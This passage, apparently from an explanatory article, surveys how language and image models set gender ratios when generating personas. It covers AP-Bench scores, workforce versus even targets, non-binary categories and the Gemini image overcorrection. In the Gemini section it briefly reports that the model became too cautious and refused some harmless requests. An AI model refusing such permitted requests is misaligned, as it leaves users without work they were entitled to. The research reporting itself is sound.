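With logarithms to base 2, the score is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. With an even target for two genders, the highest possible score is about 0.31, which occurs when every character has the same gender. If they are all women, for example, *M* is 75% women and 25% men, and the score is ½ × (0.415 + 0.208).

When the prompt didn't mention gender, the models' average scores ranged from 0.116 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.291 for GPT-5.6. If a model had the same gender split for every job and country, a score of 0.116 would mean a split of roughly 86 to 14, and 0.291 would mean more than 99 to 1.

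These are separate from the benchmark's headline scores of 0.508 to 0.606, which cover race, religion and sexual orientation. Zheng and colleagues left gender out of the headline scores because the population sources record sex, while the stories describe gender.

The gender score also doesn't show whether a set leans male or female, since a set of only men would get 0.31 too. A smaller experiment by the same researchers does show this. It covered nurses, engineers and chief executives in four countries, with 180 characters per model for each kind of prompt. One prompt didn't mention gender, and another told the model to state the character's gender without specifying which.

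| Model | Women, gender not mentioned | Women, model told to state a gender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 | 88% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79% | 48% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 57% | 79% |

Prompting the model to consider gender clearly isn't the same as asking for balance. Only Gemini moved towards an even split, and its 48% is an average over three jobs, so the nurses could still be female and the engineers male.

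The models don't match the workforce either. For stories set in the United States, Zheng and colleagues also calculated the scores using workforce shares for each job. All six models were slightly further from the workforce than from the resident population on average (0.32 against 0.28 for GPT-5.6). The distance varies widely between jobs, because a set of only female nurses is close to the real workforce and a set of only female engineers is very far from it.

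### Workforce shares or equal shares

Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, argue for matching the gender ratios of the real workforce. They define bias as distance from whichever distribution suits the application, and argue that a model that doesn't reflect reality is more likely to mislead people, for example in fact-checking and healthcare.

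The choice of ratio changed their results. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 assistants showed no bias when compared with an even split, but notable bias when compared with the US workforce, where, for example, 92% of dental assistants are women. However, the test measured how well the models predicted fixed sentences that pair a job with a gendered word, and models that pass it may still write very unbalanced personas.

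The argument from accuracy is strongest for questions of fact, such as what share of dental assistants are women. An invented dental assistant can be a man without misleading anyone. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish tests of the world as it is from tests of the world as it should be. They found that more than half of 37 fairness benchmarks did not clearly test either, because tasks such as completing "The woman worked as" leave the aim open. A request for a persona that gives only a job title also leaves the aim open, so the person who writes the prompt has to choose one.

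"Match the real world" can also be read in more than one way. Song and Hong compared one fixed collection of Korean personas with official statistics, and the distance between them varied with the month of the statistics and the definition of the population. A workforce target therefore needs a source and a date, just as an even target needs a list of genders.

Zheng and colleagues also object to equal shares, because giving every category the same share makes each member of a small category count for more than each member of a large one. This is a serious problem for religions but hardly one for women and men, since weighting each person equally gives almost the same result as weighting each gender equally. Their argument therefore supports a ratio very close to half and half, though for a different reason than the practical ones about coverage and comparison.

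In fiction, a single story needs no ratio. For a collection, such as a series of children's stories about jobs, a roughly even split is the better default, because the stories can shape what children think is possible and readers don't rely on them for labour statistics. A novelist writing realistically about a particular shipyard, however, can reasonably want to match its actual ratio.

Design personas should have the same gender ratio as the product's users if the team knows that ratio. If it doesn't, or if it wants to be sure of noticing problems that affect the smaller group, equal numbers are safer.

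The right gender ratio is clearest for simulations. *Synthia* (2025) describes a method in which a language model infers each persona's demographics from a life story, and each real survey respondent is then paired with the most similar persona. The personas are meant to match the people who answered the survey, even if those people don't match the country's population. Historical scenes should likewise follow the record of who was there.

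Some people will want more than half women, at least in jobs where readers expect men. Zheng and colleagues don't oppose such corrective targets, but they point out that a target must specify which groups' shares should grow, which should shrink, and by how much. They calculate it by multiplying each group's population share by a chosen weight, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Raising the share of women from 49.8% to 77% would require giving each woman about 3.4 times the weight of each man. A publisher of careers leaflets might defend a weight like that, but would have to explain why it isn't 2 or 5. The models' own shares of 77% to 100% women can't count as a corrective target without evidence that someone chose them.

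### Non-binary people

A request for half women and half men excludes non-binary people. According to *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), many studies of gender bias in language models still consider only two genders. AP-Bench compares only female and male characters, so a model that wrote 40% women, 40% men and 20% non-binary people would get the same gender score as one that wrote half women and half men. Counting only two genders probably had little effect on the results above. When the prompt didn't mention gender, Zheng and colleagues could count at least 93% of the characters as women or men for every combination of model, job, country and format.

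Adding a third gender category also changes the target for women, by an amount that depends on the rule. The table shows the targets that four rules give for a set of 24 personas.

| Rule | Women | Men | Non-binary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half women, half men | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Equal shares for three groups | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2% non-binary, the rest even | 12 | 12 | 0 (0.48 before rounding) |
| At least two non-binary people, the rest even | 11 | 11 | 2 |

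The 2% is close to the non-binary share in two large persona collections. *PersonaFactory* (2026) presents 743,010 profiles, of which 48.9% are female, 49.1% male and 2.0% non-binary. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), about 1.6% of the personas are non-binary or gender-neutral. Neither figure estimates a real population, and the UN figures behind most of AP-Bench's gender targets record only female and male. Model defaults are no guide either, since GPT-4o made 29% of its personas non-binary in *The Personality Trap*.

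A small percentage works as a target for a large collection of personas, but it can leave a group out of a small set entirely. If each of 24 personas has a 2% chance of being non-binary, the set has only a 38% chance of including one. A design team that wants to consider non-binary users therefore needs a minimum number instead of a percentage. Zheng and colleagues note that the team still has to decide which groups the minimum covers and how to divide the remaining places.

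Equal shares for women, men and non-binary people would suit a study that compares how a model portrays each gender, since the study needs enough personas of each. As a general rule, equal shares are unstable because they depend on how researchers divide the groups. If they split the non-binary group in two, say into agender and genderfluid people, the target for women falls from a third to a quarter even though the population hasn't changed. Giving each person equal weight avoids this, because the two new groups divide the old group's share.

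Leaving gender unstated is another option, but it doesn't satisfy everyone it is meant to include. When Gaba and colleagues showed ChatGPT's stories about "a person" to non-binary and transgender readers, some liked the neutrality. Others noticed that non-binary people were missing, and three were offended by the lack of diversity.

### When the prompt already settles the gender

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) lists racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers and Vikings, as well as female popes, among Gemini's images. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that critics, including Elon Musk, were calling the company "woke".

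Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave the company's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users who ask for football players or someone walking a dog may want that. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

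The case became an argument against diversity adjustments in general. A US executive order in the Federal Register (2025) cites a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and attributes this to training that put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy. Google's account supports a narrower objection, that the adjustment was applied to prompts that ruled it out. It doesn't show that showing a range of people is wrong when the prompt leaves race and sex open, as with a person walking a dog.

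In experiments from the same period, a simple instruction could cause the same error. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked two image models to show people who took part in real historical events. Adding a request for gender diversity lowered DALL-E 3's accuracy about which genders were present from 78% to 72% or 70%, depending on the wording. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell by about one point at most. When the researchers also gave DALL-E 3 relevant facts from Wikipedia, its accuracy returned to 78% or 79%. In *FairImagen* (2025), a prompt-based method also added women to historically male roles, for example a medieval blacksmith.

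Letting the model choose the gender ratio doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. *Synthetic History* (2025) found that the image model FLUX.1 showed too many men across five centuries, even in scenes of cooking and dining. The paper compared the images with GPT-4o's estimates of who would have been present rather than with historical records, so the size of the error is uncertain.

A better remedy is to check first whether the prompt fixes the gender. Friedrich and colleagues tested this on 60 short prompts. Some, such as "farmer", left gender and race open, while others, such as "nun" and "pope", fixed one of them. Most image models produced too little variety for the open prompts. Adobe's Firefly produced more, but also varied attributes that the prompt had fixed. The best results came from having a language model decide which attributes were open and rewrite the prompt to match.

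Even this check depends on the purpose. Their list treats "president of the United States" as male because no woman has held the office, which is right for describing past presidents but wrong for a novel set in 2050.

Text models can make a related mistake. Wang, Phan and colleagues give an example in which Claude said that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. They also found that some existing methods for reducing bias made models worse at recognising real differences. For personas, adding "unless the role or setting determines their gender" to the request for balance can be enough to prevent this. A program that assigns genders needs the same exception, or it will make some nuns male.

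### What a request for half does now

Overcorrection can also mean overshooting the target. Chen and colleagues found that many models now favour women in stories about work, so asking for half women often means asking for fewer women than the model writes by default. With GPT-3, which wrote mostly men, the same request meant asking for more. If a model makes 77% to 100% of its US chief executives women, an even target would remove 27 to 50 women from a set of 100, and matching the real workforce would remove 44 to 67.

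An even target would still raise the share of women where the default is male, as it is for construction workers, truck drivers and talking animals. The effect can also depend on the language of the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues checked their prompts on a DeepSeek model, 68% of the characters were women in English and 43% in Chinese, so an even target would lower the share of women in English and raise it in Chinese.

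Whether having fewer women is a loss depends on why someone wanted balance. A design team with 95 women among its 100 personas is likely to overlook what men need, and an even split would fix that. But an even split would work against someone who wants readers to see more women running companies. They would do better to ask for a higher share of women and give the reason.

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a tool that makes people state such a choice. It is for image generators, and they tested it mainly on skin tone, but the procedure would work for personas. The user picks equal shares, real-world shares or a custom mix. For real-world shares, a language model looks up the figures and records its sources and how confident it is. The tool then divides the images among the groups in the chosen proportions and records the target so that anyone can compare it with the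 result. If the figures are missing or unreliable, the tool uses equal shares unless the user has chosen something else.
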